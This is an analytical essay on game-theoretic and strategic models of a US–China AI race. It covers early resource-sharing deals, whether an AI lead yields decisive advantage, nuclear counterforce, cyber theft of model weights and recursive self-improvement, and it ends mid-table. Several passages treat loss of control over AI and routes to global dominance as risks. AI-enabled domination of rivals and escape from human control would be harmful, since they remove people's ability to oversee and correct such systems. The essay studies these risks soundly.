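Forethought's main objection to its own proposal is that parties to an early deal may bind themselves before they understand what they are giving away, as Castile did when it gave up its claim to part of Brazil without knowing that Brazil existed.

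Forethought distinguishes two kinds of regret about agreeing to share. In the ordinary kind, a state that would have won the race may wish it had not promised to share, although the promise was reasonable at the time. In the more serious kind, a party later realises that its reasoning was poor from the start, perhaps because it never considered what the resources could do. Societies forbid children to take on debt or sign long-term employment contracts for a similar reason. Forethought also cites Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they quickly sold their vouchers for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich.

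Governments have more expert advice than those citizens did, but they could still misjudge a technology that nobody has built. A country's values may also change, and its leaders may not understand or trust what AI systems tell them about a proposed deal.

A simple protection would be to commit only part of the future resources. Forethought suggests a cap for individuals of, say, 10 percent of their eventual claim. If its two great powers agreed only that the winner would leave the loser a tenth of the 10,000 units, the race at even odds would be worth as much to each as 3,000 guaranteed units, compared with 100 without a deal and 5,000 with an even split. Each would keep the chance of winning most of the resources, and neither would have to commit all of them in advance.

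The two could also limit the deal to resources they expect to use within about 20 years and renegotiate before it expires. But a side that was stronger by then would demand better terms, so both might race to be the stronger one. A third possibility is to let a future AI model, chosen by both parties, cancel the deal if it judges that they badly misunderstood the terms when they signed. Between states, this could weaken the promise that makes the deal worth having, because a state that had pulled ahead would have a strong reason to claim that it had misunderstood.

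## Does leading in AI confer lasting dominance?

An early deal is worth most to states that expect the winner to dominate them, so its value depends heavily on q, the probability that winning confers a decisive strategic advantage. A leader might gain such an advantage by outgrowing every other economy, building weapons that nobody can resist, disabling its rivals' nuclear forces, or crippling those rivals with cyber operations.

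Whether a lead in AI confers lasting dominance depends on the size of the lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that any level of AI would dominate everything weaker, even a system one step behind, though much writing about the race assumes that one would. If AI improves in many small steps, a state at step 30 might dominate a rival at step 15 but not one at step 29. The winner would then have to finish well ahead to dominate its rivals.

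### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country could in principle become dominant without threatening anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers how this could happen and calls its conclusions tentative. When two economies grow at the same constant rate, the ratio of their sizes stays the same. AI that could do all mental and physical work might end this pattern. A country could spend its output on more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output to reinvest, so growth would speed up as the economy expanded.

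Forethought illustrates this with the curve Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is an economy's starting output and k is a constant. On this curve, the growth rate is k times current output, so the bigger economy always grows faster. Suppose that one bloc starts with 60 percent of world output and the other with 40 percent, that they neither trade nor copy each other, and that they start out growing at 6 and 4 percent a year:

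| Year | Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

The larger bloc gains most of its advantage at the end, when it is growing by more than 50% a year. Soon afterwards the formula gives the bloc infinite output, which is impossible, so the result depends on how long growth keeps accelerating. Forethought thinks output would eventually have to double every couple of years for one country to leave the rest behind.

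Many economists expect nothing like this. A growth model from RAND, an American research organisation, suggests that adopting AI agents could add 3.8 percentage points to annual growth between 2025 and 2045. With ordinary growth of 2 percent, output would then double about every 12 years. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* points out how sensitive such models are to one exponent, which measures whether extra inputs bring diminishing or increasing returns. If it is slightly below 1, growth eventually slows, and if it is above 1, output grows ever faster towards infinity.

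Even if growth did accelerate, a leader with less than half of world output could not outgrow everyone else, because the others could trade among themselves and form a larger bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, but together with its allies it already produces more than half. Forethought notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. A share of one quarter cannot rise eightfold, but if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States 73 percent of world output.

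The objection Forethought finds most convincing is that other countries would copy the leader. American AI systems would be most profitable when combined with factories, workers and raw materials, most of which are abroad. An American company might therefore sell its AI's advice to a German manufacturer, whose workers would use it to build advanced robots in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block very profitable sales by its own companies. Forethought thinks a country could outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort of this kind. It thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that shuts out authoritarian countries, since export controls on chips are already a step in that direction.

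A reader commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong argued that spying and copying happen at human speed. If AI had made the leader's research many times faster, a stolen design would be obsolete before the thief could use it, so even a small country with a head start of months or years might outgrow everyone. But AI software might stop improving long before the leader had finished building robots and factories. Other countries would then get equally good AI while they still had time to catch up.

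An economic lead might also be temporary. Once the leader approached the limits of what technology can do, its growth would slow and others would close the gap. Forethought suggests that the leader could make its lead permanent by claiming the solar system's resources first, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. A country with 90 percent of world output might be able to capture at least 90 percent of those resources. But its rivals would foresee this and have strong reason to stop it while they still could.

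### New weapons

Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War shows what a technological lead can do on a battlefield. To win a similar victory over a great power, the leader in AI would have to design weapons that made existing ones nearly useless and build them in large numbers before its rivals could copy them or find a defence.

The main objection is that weapons must be manufactured as well as designed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier technologies with many uses and concluded that a country is unlikely to turn advances in AI quickly into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. Progress has been slower in robotics than in software, so a state might have excellent designs but too few factories to build the weapons.

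How long rivals have to respond to a leader in AI depends partly on how fast the leader can build factories. If the leader starts with 1 percent of the production capacity it needs, and capacity doubles every year, it will need between six and seven years to build the rest, which gives rivals time to respond. With capacity doubling every month, it will need less than seven months. Forethought estimated that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AGI arrived, but later thought that faster doubling was more plausible if AI software improved rapidly first.

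### Disabling a rival's nuclear retaliation

Economic and conventional military superiority do not give a state control over a nuclear-armed rival. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, illustrated this in an interview with 80,000 Hours by comparing the United States and Russia. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States cannot force Russia to give way on matters that Russia cares enough about. A nuclear-armed state can respond to a demand by raising the risk of nuclear war, so contests between such states depend less on which is stronger than on which is willing to run the greater risk.

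Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argue that the winner of the AI race will not rule the world if nuclear deterrence survives. Deterrence requires each state to have a secure second strike, meaning that it could absorb a nuclear attack and still devastate the attacker. Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe three ways an attacker could remove this ability: destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut the communications its leaders need to order a launch, or build missile defences that stop whatever the rival launches.

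Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. An attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar, so the search would rely mainly on sound, but the ocean is noisy and submarines are built to be quiet. Nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other.

AI might help an attacker find submarines by combining faint signals from many sources, such as sonar, disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field and surface wakes that satellites can detect. Underwater drones could add a permanent network of sensors, but the network would need enormous numbers of them, some in waters where the defender could sabotage them. The defender could also jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines to create false targets. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed one submarine could lose many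 cities.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, nevertheless argues that a large enough lead in AI could make a disarming strike possible. In a related essay, Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, says that a state would have a decisive strategic advantage if it could disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage. The argument is strongest when the attacker combines several methods, because then none of them has to be perfect. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, whose author gives low credence to a first strike working alone, puts China's arsenal at about 600 warheads. The figures below assume that the attack destroys some of these and that missile defences then stop some of the rest:

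| Success rate of each stage | Warheads left after the attack | Expected to get through | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 6 | 0.2% |
| 95% | 30 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 99% | 6 | 0.06 | 94% |

The success rates are invented, and the last column assumes that the defences stop or miss each warhead independently, but one hidden flaw might let them all through. An attacker would also need to know whether its system worked at 95 or 99 percent, and it could not find out without starting a nuclear war. Lalwani asks whether an American president would believe an AI system that reported with certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

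Fearon makes this point about testing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection. He argues that AGI will produce neither a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared opponent nor a perfect defence. The defender has too many cheap responses, including decoys, unpredictable movements, computers cut off from outside networks and other ways to deliver a bomb. Even a state with a huge economic and military lead could not safely invade a nuclear power. He worries more that AGI would help small groups build weapons of mass destruction.

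AI may make weapons easier to hide. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes Edward Geist's view that AI may be a "fog of war machine" that helps armies deceive each other more than it helps them see.

These replies work best if the defender has time to make them. Winter-Levy cites a paper in which Tom Stefanick considers how each side might respond to the other's advances and expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. But the Soviet Union fell behind at times between the 1960s and the 1980s, when the United States was quite good at tracking its submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. To disarm the Soviet Union, the United States would still have had to find all of them, along with every mobile launcher and missile silo. Lalwani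 grants that a very fast take-off in AI could change the conclusion, because the defender might have no time to respond.

A state could also be wrong about whether its weapons would survive. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do, regardless of what it can really do. A government that expects to lose its deterrent soon may attack first, even if its fear is mistaken, so two states could fight over a decisive advantage that neither was going to get. A 2018 RAND report, quoted in Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018), warned that a tracking system could be destabilising merely because others thought it worked, and that a nearly effective system might be more dangerous than one that already worked.

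A trailing state can reduce q by adding decoys, spreading out its forces and keeping its command systems off shared networks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends a version of this to the United States: becoming more resilient and developing counters to AI-enabled weapons, so that it can avoid disaster however the race goes. If both sides did this, each would have less to fear from coming second.

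### Cyber operations

A cyber attack could help with the other routes to dominance. It might disable the networks that carry nuclear orders, steal weapon designs, or extend the attacker's lead by damaging a rival's AI project. To gain dominance by cyber attack alone, the attacker would have to break into many well-defended systems, keep that access hidden until all the attacks were ready, and do damage that the victim could not repair or retaliate for.

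The best evidence for this route is how badly defended some valuable targets are. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a scale of five security levels for AI developers. A developer at the highest level can resist a top-priority operation by a powerful state. Observers generally put AI companies at level two or three, and reaching level four or five would take much longer than a few months. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think nothing currently prevents a powerful state from stealing a model.

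Past cyber attacks give less reason to expect dominance. Few have done severe damage to a chosen target, even in wars involving the leading cyber powers. AI might change this by finding software flaws much faster, but defenders can use it to find and repair the same flaws. Nobody knows which side will benefit more. Cyber attacks also have little direct effect on equipment that has no connection to a network, including some that a nuclear power would use to retaliate. Cyber attacks are therefore more likely to change a lead in the AI race by a few months than to give anyone dominance over a great power.

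### How long leads last

Leads between AI developers have so far been short enough for rivals to close, partly because pushing the frontier forward costs more than following it, when a developer already knows what works. Forethought gives the example of OpenAI's reasoning model o1, whose announcement included a graph of how its performance improved when it had more computing power to answer a question. The graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek then developed its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. A developer can also buy answers from a rival's model through the rival's ordinary online service and train its own system on them.

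Some of these leads are small on the scale that researchers use to compare models, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7 and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. At that rate, roughly a point a month, a competitor one point behind is about a month behind.

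More computing power can also make up for worse algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that, as algorithms improve, the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a state six months behind in algorithms could match the leader by using about 1.7 times as much computing power (roughly the square root of 3). This is part of why controls on chips matter. The calculation assumes that better algorithms help small and large systems equally, but there is evidence that they help large ones more.

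Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also count the risk that rivals will sabotage or attack a leader, and conclude that racing alone is worth less than its supporters think. They express this in a game between two states. Each state gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, the state that holds back gets 0, and they lower the racing state's payoff from 4 to 3. With this change, racing is no longer always better than holding back.

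With these numbers, a state has no reason yet to hold back. If its rival holds back, the state gets 3 either way. If its rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. If racing alone were worth only 2, the state should hold back if it thought its rival was more than 50 percent likely to do the same. If racing alone were worth 2.9, it would need to be 91 percent sure. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that the exact numbers matter little and rely on the further argument that racing makes a rival more likely to race. Their case for restraint therefore depends on how rivals respond to each other as well as on doubts about dominance.

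### Why short leads could still become decisive

A lead of a few months matters much more if progress becomes very fast, because a fixed gap in time then becomes a widening gap in ability, as with Kokotajlo's two accelerating cars. If capacity doubles every two years, a state with a six-month lead has about 1.2 times the follower's capacity. If capacity doubles every six months, the leader has twice as much, and if it doubles every month, 64 times as much. We therefore cannot infer from the short leads of recent years what would happen if AI began to speed up its own development.

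Cunningham and colleagues examine when that would happen. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms. Such a loop does not have to accelerate, because discoveries also become harder to make. The authors ask whether progress would keep speeding up if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed the same. In their model it would if

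(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1.

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 percent. For the return to research, the authors divide the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. They assume both triple every year, which makes this term 1. They put the last term at 6.5 because the capabilities index rises by about 6.5 points when computing power grows 2.7-fold, and they assume better algorithms have the same effect. The middle term then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means every extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent.

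Evidence on the middle term comes from a survey in which Anthropic staff reported that using Claude made them four times as productive. The index rose by 16 points over the relevant period, so a fourfold gain is about 9 percent per point. Reaching 15 percent per point would have required a more than ninefold gain. The authors think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In another survey, by the research organisation METR, technical workers reported being 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would be only 2 to 4 percent per point over the same 16 points.

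This suggests that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration, but the conclusion depends on which growth estimates are used. The calculation uses a 2024 estimate for the growth of algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate of tenfold growth a year. With that estimate and everything else unchanged, the return to research rises from 1 to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, which is below 9 percent. On the other hand, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

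The 9 percent is also an average over more than a year, and the effect has probably been growing. If the first 11 points brought only a 1.5-fold gain and the last five brought the rest, the recent rate would be about 22 percent a point, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Anthropic's other measurements have also risen, but none measures this term directly. The company reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though more code does not necessarily mean more discoveries. In a comparison of research decisions, its Mythos Preview model did better than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, while Claude models from 2025 did so 50 percent of the time. Choosing well at one point in a project is only part of doing research,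 and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the results.

Even an acceleration in AI progress could be brief. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computing needs to zero, training would still require half as much computing power as before. Progress would jump and then stall until AI could improve the other process too. Shortages of data or of computing power for experiments could have a similar effect.

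An acceleration might also be too narrow to produce dominance. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is likely to speed up first at tasks with easily checked results, such as programming and mathematics. A state could then be years ahead in software but no better at finding submarines or building missiles. But progress in software might eventually spread to these other fields. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that small differences in technical skill between companies or states could turn into large differences in power.

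The leader would also have to keep control of its AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum share Katzke and Futerman's worry that very fast progress leaves too little time to ensure this. Faster progress therefore raises q by less than it raises the chance of a large lead.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The closest historical test of a lead in a revolutionary technology is the period from July 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. This monopoly lasted about four years, less than American officials expected. Shortly before the first Soviet test, American intelligence still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for it. Soviet spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had passed on details of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it.

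The American nuclear monopoly gave the United States little control over the Soviet Union, which tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, supported a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 and blockaded West Berlin that June. The United States sent bombers to Britain but did not use force to break the blockade, and instead supplied the city by air. The monopoly may have made Stalin more cautious and reassured Western Europe, although historians cannot easily separate its influence from that of American economic power.

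One reason is that the lead was smaller than it sounds. The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948, while the Soviet army was strong enough to threaten Western Europe. Washington also chose not to attack while it had the advantage and proposed international control of atomic energy. Because the outcome depended partly on what a democracy was willing to do with its weapons, a more ruthless government might have gained more from the same four years.

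AI differs from the atomic bomb in ways that could make a lead either more or less lasting. AI may help to build better AI, which would widen a lead, whereas atomic bombs did not help scientists design better bombs. But a state that steals an AI model can run it as soon as it has enough chips, while the Soviet Union needed years to build reactors and produce plutonium even with a stolen bomb design. China and Russia also have nuclear weapons now, so an AI leader would have to overcome a deterrent that the United States did not face before the Soviet Union built its own bomb.

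### Putting a number on q

Most of the published forecasts concern the speed of AI progress. In a survey METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective computing power, which combines more chips with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record of prediction, gave it 8 percent. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60 percent. Cunningham and colleagues report both forecasts. Neither is an estimate of q, since AI progress could speed up a great deal without giving anyone dominance. Kokotajlo's 2019 figure of 30 percent for gradual progress does concern a decisive advantage, but it is one person's judgement, and he later corrected part of the argument for it.

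Even if AI progress accelerates quickly, q depends on several further steps. Suppose, for illustration, that a state that wins the race has a 50 percent chance of gaining a very large lead. If it does, it has a 60 percent chance of keeping both the lead and control of its AI, and if it keeps both, a 30 percent chance of overcoming its rivals' nuclear forces. Then q is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.09. For q to reach 0.9, the three probabilities would have to average about 97 percent. Someone who believes in a very fast take-off may reasonably give high figures for all three, because the speed that creates the lead also gives rivals less time to protect their weapons. But to overcome those weapons, the leader would still have to trust an untested system with the survival of its own cities.

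## How much would each side gain from a deal?

A low q makes an AI race less frightening. Even if q is high, both sides might not gain much by avoiding a race, because their gain also depends on how they value part of the prize and on what the race might destroy. In Forethought's example, the deal surplus at even odds is as large as 9,800 units mainly because both states value resources logarithmically.

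### What part of the prize is worth

The table below uses Forethought's outcomes (10,000 units for the winner and 1 for the loser) and varies only how both sides value resources. The valuations are illustrative because nobody has measured how a government would value a share of superintelligence.

| Value of r units | Certainty equivalent at even odds | Surplus at p = 0.5 | Surplus at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
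| −1/r | 2 | 9,996 | 9,989 |
| log r | 100 | 9,800 | 6,016 |
| √r | 2,550 | 4,900 | 1,763 |
| r | 5,000 | about 0 | about 0 |
| r² | 7,071 | −4,142 | −2,649 |

In the top row, the states fear the worst outcome so much that even a 90 percent favourite would settle for a guaranteed 10 units. When value rises in proportion to resources, the two certainty equivalents add up to the whole prize whatever p is, so a deal offers no gain. In the bottom row, each state would rather gamble than take its average winnings for certain. At even odds, a race would have to destroy about 29 percent of the prize before there was any guaranteed division that both would accept.

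Destruction adds most to the surplus from a deal when states don't mind risk. If racing destroys 10 percent of the prize, states that value resources proportionally gain a surplus of about 1,000 units at any odds, which is Powell's result again. For states that value resources logarithmically, the same loss raises the surplus at even odds only from 9,800 to about 9,810 units.

If the winner left the loser 10 units instead of 1, the logarithmic surplus at even odds would fall only to about 9,370. Doubt about whether either side will dominate reduces the surplus more. If q is 0.09, as in the earlier illustration, and each side ends up with 5,000 units when neither dominates, the logarithmic surplus is about 2,970, still almost a third of the prize.

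The two states may also value resources differently. If the United States values them proportionally and China by their logarithm, the surplus at even odds is 4,900 units. The United States would insist on half the prize, while China would accept 1 percent. If they split the surplus equally, the United States would get about 7,450 units and China about 2,550, even though each was equally likely to win. Each government therefore has a reason to hide how much it fears losing, which could make the bargain harder to reach.

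Parties with different attitudes to risk can also gain from a deal that depends on the size of the prize. In another example from Forethought, two people will each receive half of a prize that is equally likely to be 200 units or 20. One values every unit equally, while the other is more cautious and values units by their logarithm. The cautious person agrees to give up 30 units if the prize is large and to receive 8 if it is small. This raises the first person's average from 55 units to 66. It also raises the guaranteed amount that the cautious person would value as much as the gamble, from 31.6 units to 35.5. Two governments that cannot agree on who should lead might still insure each other against an AI boom that turns out smaller than they hoped.

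### Caring about the gap

The discussion so far has assumed that each state cares only about its own resources. Joseph Grieco argues in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that states also worry about relative gains, meaning how much more a partner gets from a deal than they do. No world government protects states from one another, so a partner may later become an enemy. Grieco expects a state to turn down a deal that would bring it large gains if its partner would gain even more.

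Grieco also expresses this concern as a formula:

value of a deal = own payoff − k × (partner's payoff − own payoff)

Here k measures how sensitive the state is to the gap. In *Neo-institutional realism*, Lieshout (1992) shows that the formula is milder than Grieco's general claim. If a state would gain 25 units and its partner 60, the general claim implies that the state will refuse. Under the formula with k = 0.7, the deal is worth 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so the state will accept. Lieshout also objects that Grieco neglects what happens without a deal. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will join an ally even if the ally gains far more from the alliance.

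In Grieco's formula, a state's sensitivity to relative gains, k, narrows the bargaining range but does not close it. Suppose both states value resources proportionally and racing destroys 10 percent of the 10,000 units. The range of acceptable splits is then 1,000/(1 + 2k) units wide, or 1,000 units when k is 0, 333 when k is 1 and 91 when k is 5.

If two states care only about being ahead of each other, no split can benefit both, because one side's lead is the other's deficit. They would have no joint reason to avoid a race even if it destroyed half the prize.

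Grieco was criticising scholars who thought that states could often cooperate without a world government. A simple game cannot settle that dispute because, as *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) notes, realists can convert the same payoffs into relative gains. In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, for example, mutual restraint was worth 10 to each state, and a state that raced alone got 2 while the other got 0. Grieco's formula leaves mutual restraint at 10 but makes racing alone worth 2 + 2k. If k is above 4, racing alone is worth more than mutual restraint, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

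Duncan Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) confirms that relative gains obstruct cooperation between two states, but finds that they matter much less when more states are involved. In that case, a state that refuses a good deal because its partner would gain slightly more falls behind everyone else. The race between the United States and China is close to the two-state case, where Grieco's argument is strongest. It would be less like that case if other countries could catch up while the two leaders held back.

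### Fear of subordination

States may care about a rival's gains because of what the rival could do with them. Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) links this concern to the constraints states face instead of assuming that they value being ahead for its own sake. Suppose that two states have 30 units each and that cooperation would give one 60 and the other 40. If the richer state could then conquer the poorer one but would use up 50 units doing so, it would have no reason to, and the poorer state could safely accept the deal and gain 10. If conquest would use up only 10 units, the poorer state should refuse the deal, even though it cares only about its own resources.

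In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), an exchange with Powell and Snidal, Grieco called Powell's model constructive but said it ignored other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains. He thought Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. For AI, the source Powell did model may be enough to make states care about relative gains. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could conquer its rivals with few losses, so the more likely such an advantage is, the more closely each side should watch what the other gains.

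A deal is still possible if both states fear being dominated more than they want to dominate. Suppose that dominating the rival is worth 1, being dominated is worth −10 and a balance between the two is worth 0. At even odds the race is worth −4.5 to each, so both prefer a balance. A favourite would reject a balance only if its chance of winning was above 10/11, or about 91 percent.

But states that feared subordination more than poverty would accept fewer divisions. In Forethought's example, states with logarithmic values and even odds would each accept 1 percent of the resources. A state that feared subordination would refuse if the other 99 percent let its rival dominate it. If dominance required three times the rival's resources, each side would need at least a quarter. Extra income would do little to reassure a state below that share, but a limit on its rival's military power might reassure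 it without any transfer of wealth.

### Losing control as a cost of racing

A race could end with neither state in control of the AI. Suppose racing carries a 10 percent chance of this outcome, which would leave each state with 1 unit, and a deal would avoid it. The deal would then give states that value resources proportionally a surplus of about 1,000 units, the same as if racing destroyed a tenth of the prize.

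The effect is much larger for a cautious favourite. With logarithmic values and p = 0.99, the surplus without this risk is only 879 units, because the United States is so unlikely to lose. A 10 percent risk of losing control raises the surplus to about 6,300 and lowers the guaranteed amount the United States would accept from more than 9,100 units to about 3,700. In this version, a deal remains valuable even after everyone knows who will win.

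Part of that gain might not require a deal. A state far ahead of its rivals could slow down on its own and spend the time on safety, as Aschenbrenner hopes the United States will. The deal produces that part of the gain only if the leader would otherwise take the risk because of pressure from its rival. The logarithm also works poorly for extinction. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so if losing control left both states with nothing, even the smallest risk of that would rule out racing under the formula.

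### The RAND model

Abraham and colleagues at RAND model whether two countries should race to develop AGI, taking into account the danger to both. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to develop AGI receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country is first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c when AGI arrives, which covers the harm from misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

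If only one country speeds up, it gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average from its better chance of winning, and it loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both speed up. If c is larger, they are in a trust dilemma.

With the invented values A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, the average gain from accelerating is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. If c = 1, both countries accelerate and each expects 5, but each would have expected 6 if both had stayed at the baseline pace. If c = 2, a country that accelerates alone expects 5.6, so it prefers to stay at the baseline pace if its rival does too. It should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is more than 1.6/2, or 80 percent.

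In both cases, a mutual slowdown is worth exactly c to each country, but whether the agreement will last also depends on A − B, the advantage of coming first. When c = 1, the countries could escape the prisoner's dilemma if the winner were certain to pay the loser 2 units. The difference between first and second place would fall from 8 to 4, and the gain from accelerating would fall to 0.8. An agreement to divide the prize can thus make an agreement to slow down easier to keep.

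These results depend on several assumptions. In the basic model, one country always develops AGI, so the baseline pace means slower and safer development, not a halt. The full cost c arises as soon as one country accelerates, so the other adds no danger by joining in. This is why mutual racing is stable at any value of c. If a second racer added enough danger, a country might hold back even when it knew its rival was racing.

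The model also gives both countries the same payoffs. Abraham and colleagues note that the United States may focus more on developing the most advanced systems and China on using them widely. China might then value second place more highly and have less reason to race, though the United States would still have to believe this.

In a version with many rounds, AGI may arrive in any round, and countries can respond to what their rivals did in the previous one. Suppose each country threatens to accelerate permanently if the other ever accelerates, and commercial returns before AGI are the same at either pace. Let r be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. A country that breaks the agreement has a head start for only one round, so its gain shrinks to 1.6 × (1 − r). With c = 1, the threat deters cheating if r is above 0.375.

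The rounds therefore need to be short compared with the time left before AGI, and each country has to detect cheating within one round. As AGI approaches, r falls and the threat deters less. Higher returns from the slower pace would help sustain the agreement, but companies that release better models sooner may well earn more in the meantime.

### A model of a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when two states would pause superintelligence development out of self-interest. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence.

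In the model, winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 1 − W, and losing control is worth −C to both states. W, the winner's advantage, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the winner takes everything. Each state's chance of winning depends on the gap in their capabilities and on technological uncertainty, σ. A high σ makes the outcome less predictable. A state that races improves its chance of winning, but if it wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control, while a state that pauses and still wins has no such risk.

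For two equally capable states, their formulas give these thresholds:

| W | σ | A mutual pause is stable if C is above | Pausing is best even if the rival races if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the top row, both states race if C is below 1.6, and both pause if it is above 8.9. In between, each will pause if it trusts the other to. So even when the winner takes everything, a mutual pause can hold if losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. A smaller advantage for the winner lowers both thresholds, as in the RAND model.

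An unequal race can have a different outcome. Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1 and the weaker state has a 12 percent chance of winning if both pause. It can raise that chance to 38 percent by racing while the leader pauses. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader will pause and the weaker state will race. Roussel and colleagues call this world "Subversion".

In Forethought's model, the trailing state had the most to gain from settling early. Here it is the most likely to reject a pause, because a pause alone leaves it behind. It might join if it were also sure of a share. If C is 2, the trailing state will pause once second place is worth at least 34 percent as much as winning.

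The word "pause" is misleading, because one state still wins in the model when both pause. The choice is between a risky race and a perfectly safe one. A true moratorium would leave both states without superintelligence, and the model has no payoff for that outcome. Roussel and colleagues also interpret σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations someone always builds it. A higher σ favours restraint in the model because it makes racing less effective. If the states are equally matched, one that races alone wins 82 percent of the time when σ is 0.1 and 68 percent when it is 0.2.

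The result is also sensitive to the 15 percent risk, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. If racing brought the same speed advantage but only a 5 percent risk, the threshold for a stable mutual pause in the top row would rise from 1.6 to 6.8. At 1 percent it would be about 38.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising. They cite open letters from researchers, a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. These are better evidence about researchers and the public than about the two governments that would have to pause. They also cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

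## Can AI developers and systems be jointly owned?

A trailing state might accept a pause in an AI race if it were sure of a share in what follows. One way to give it that share is to make it a part-owner of the AI companies or systems. Ownership combines three things that different parties can hold: a right to income, a right to take part in decisions, and physical control of the chips and the model weights. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

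Proposals for joint ownership divide these rights in different ways:

| Proposal | Income | Decisions | Physical control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign shareholding | Divided | Partly divided, but subject to the host's laws | Mostly with the host |
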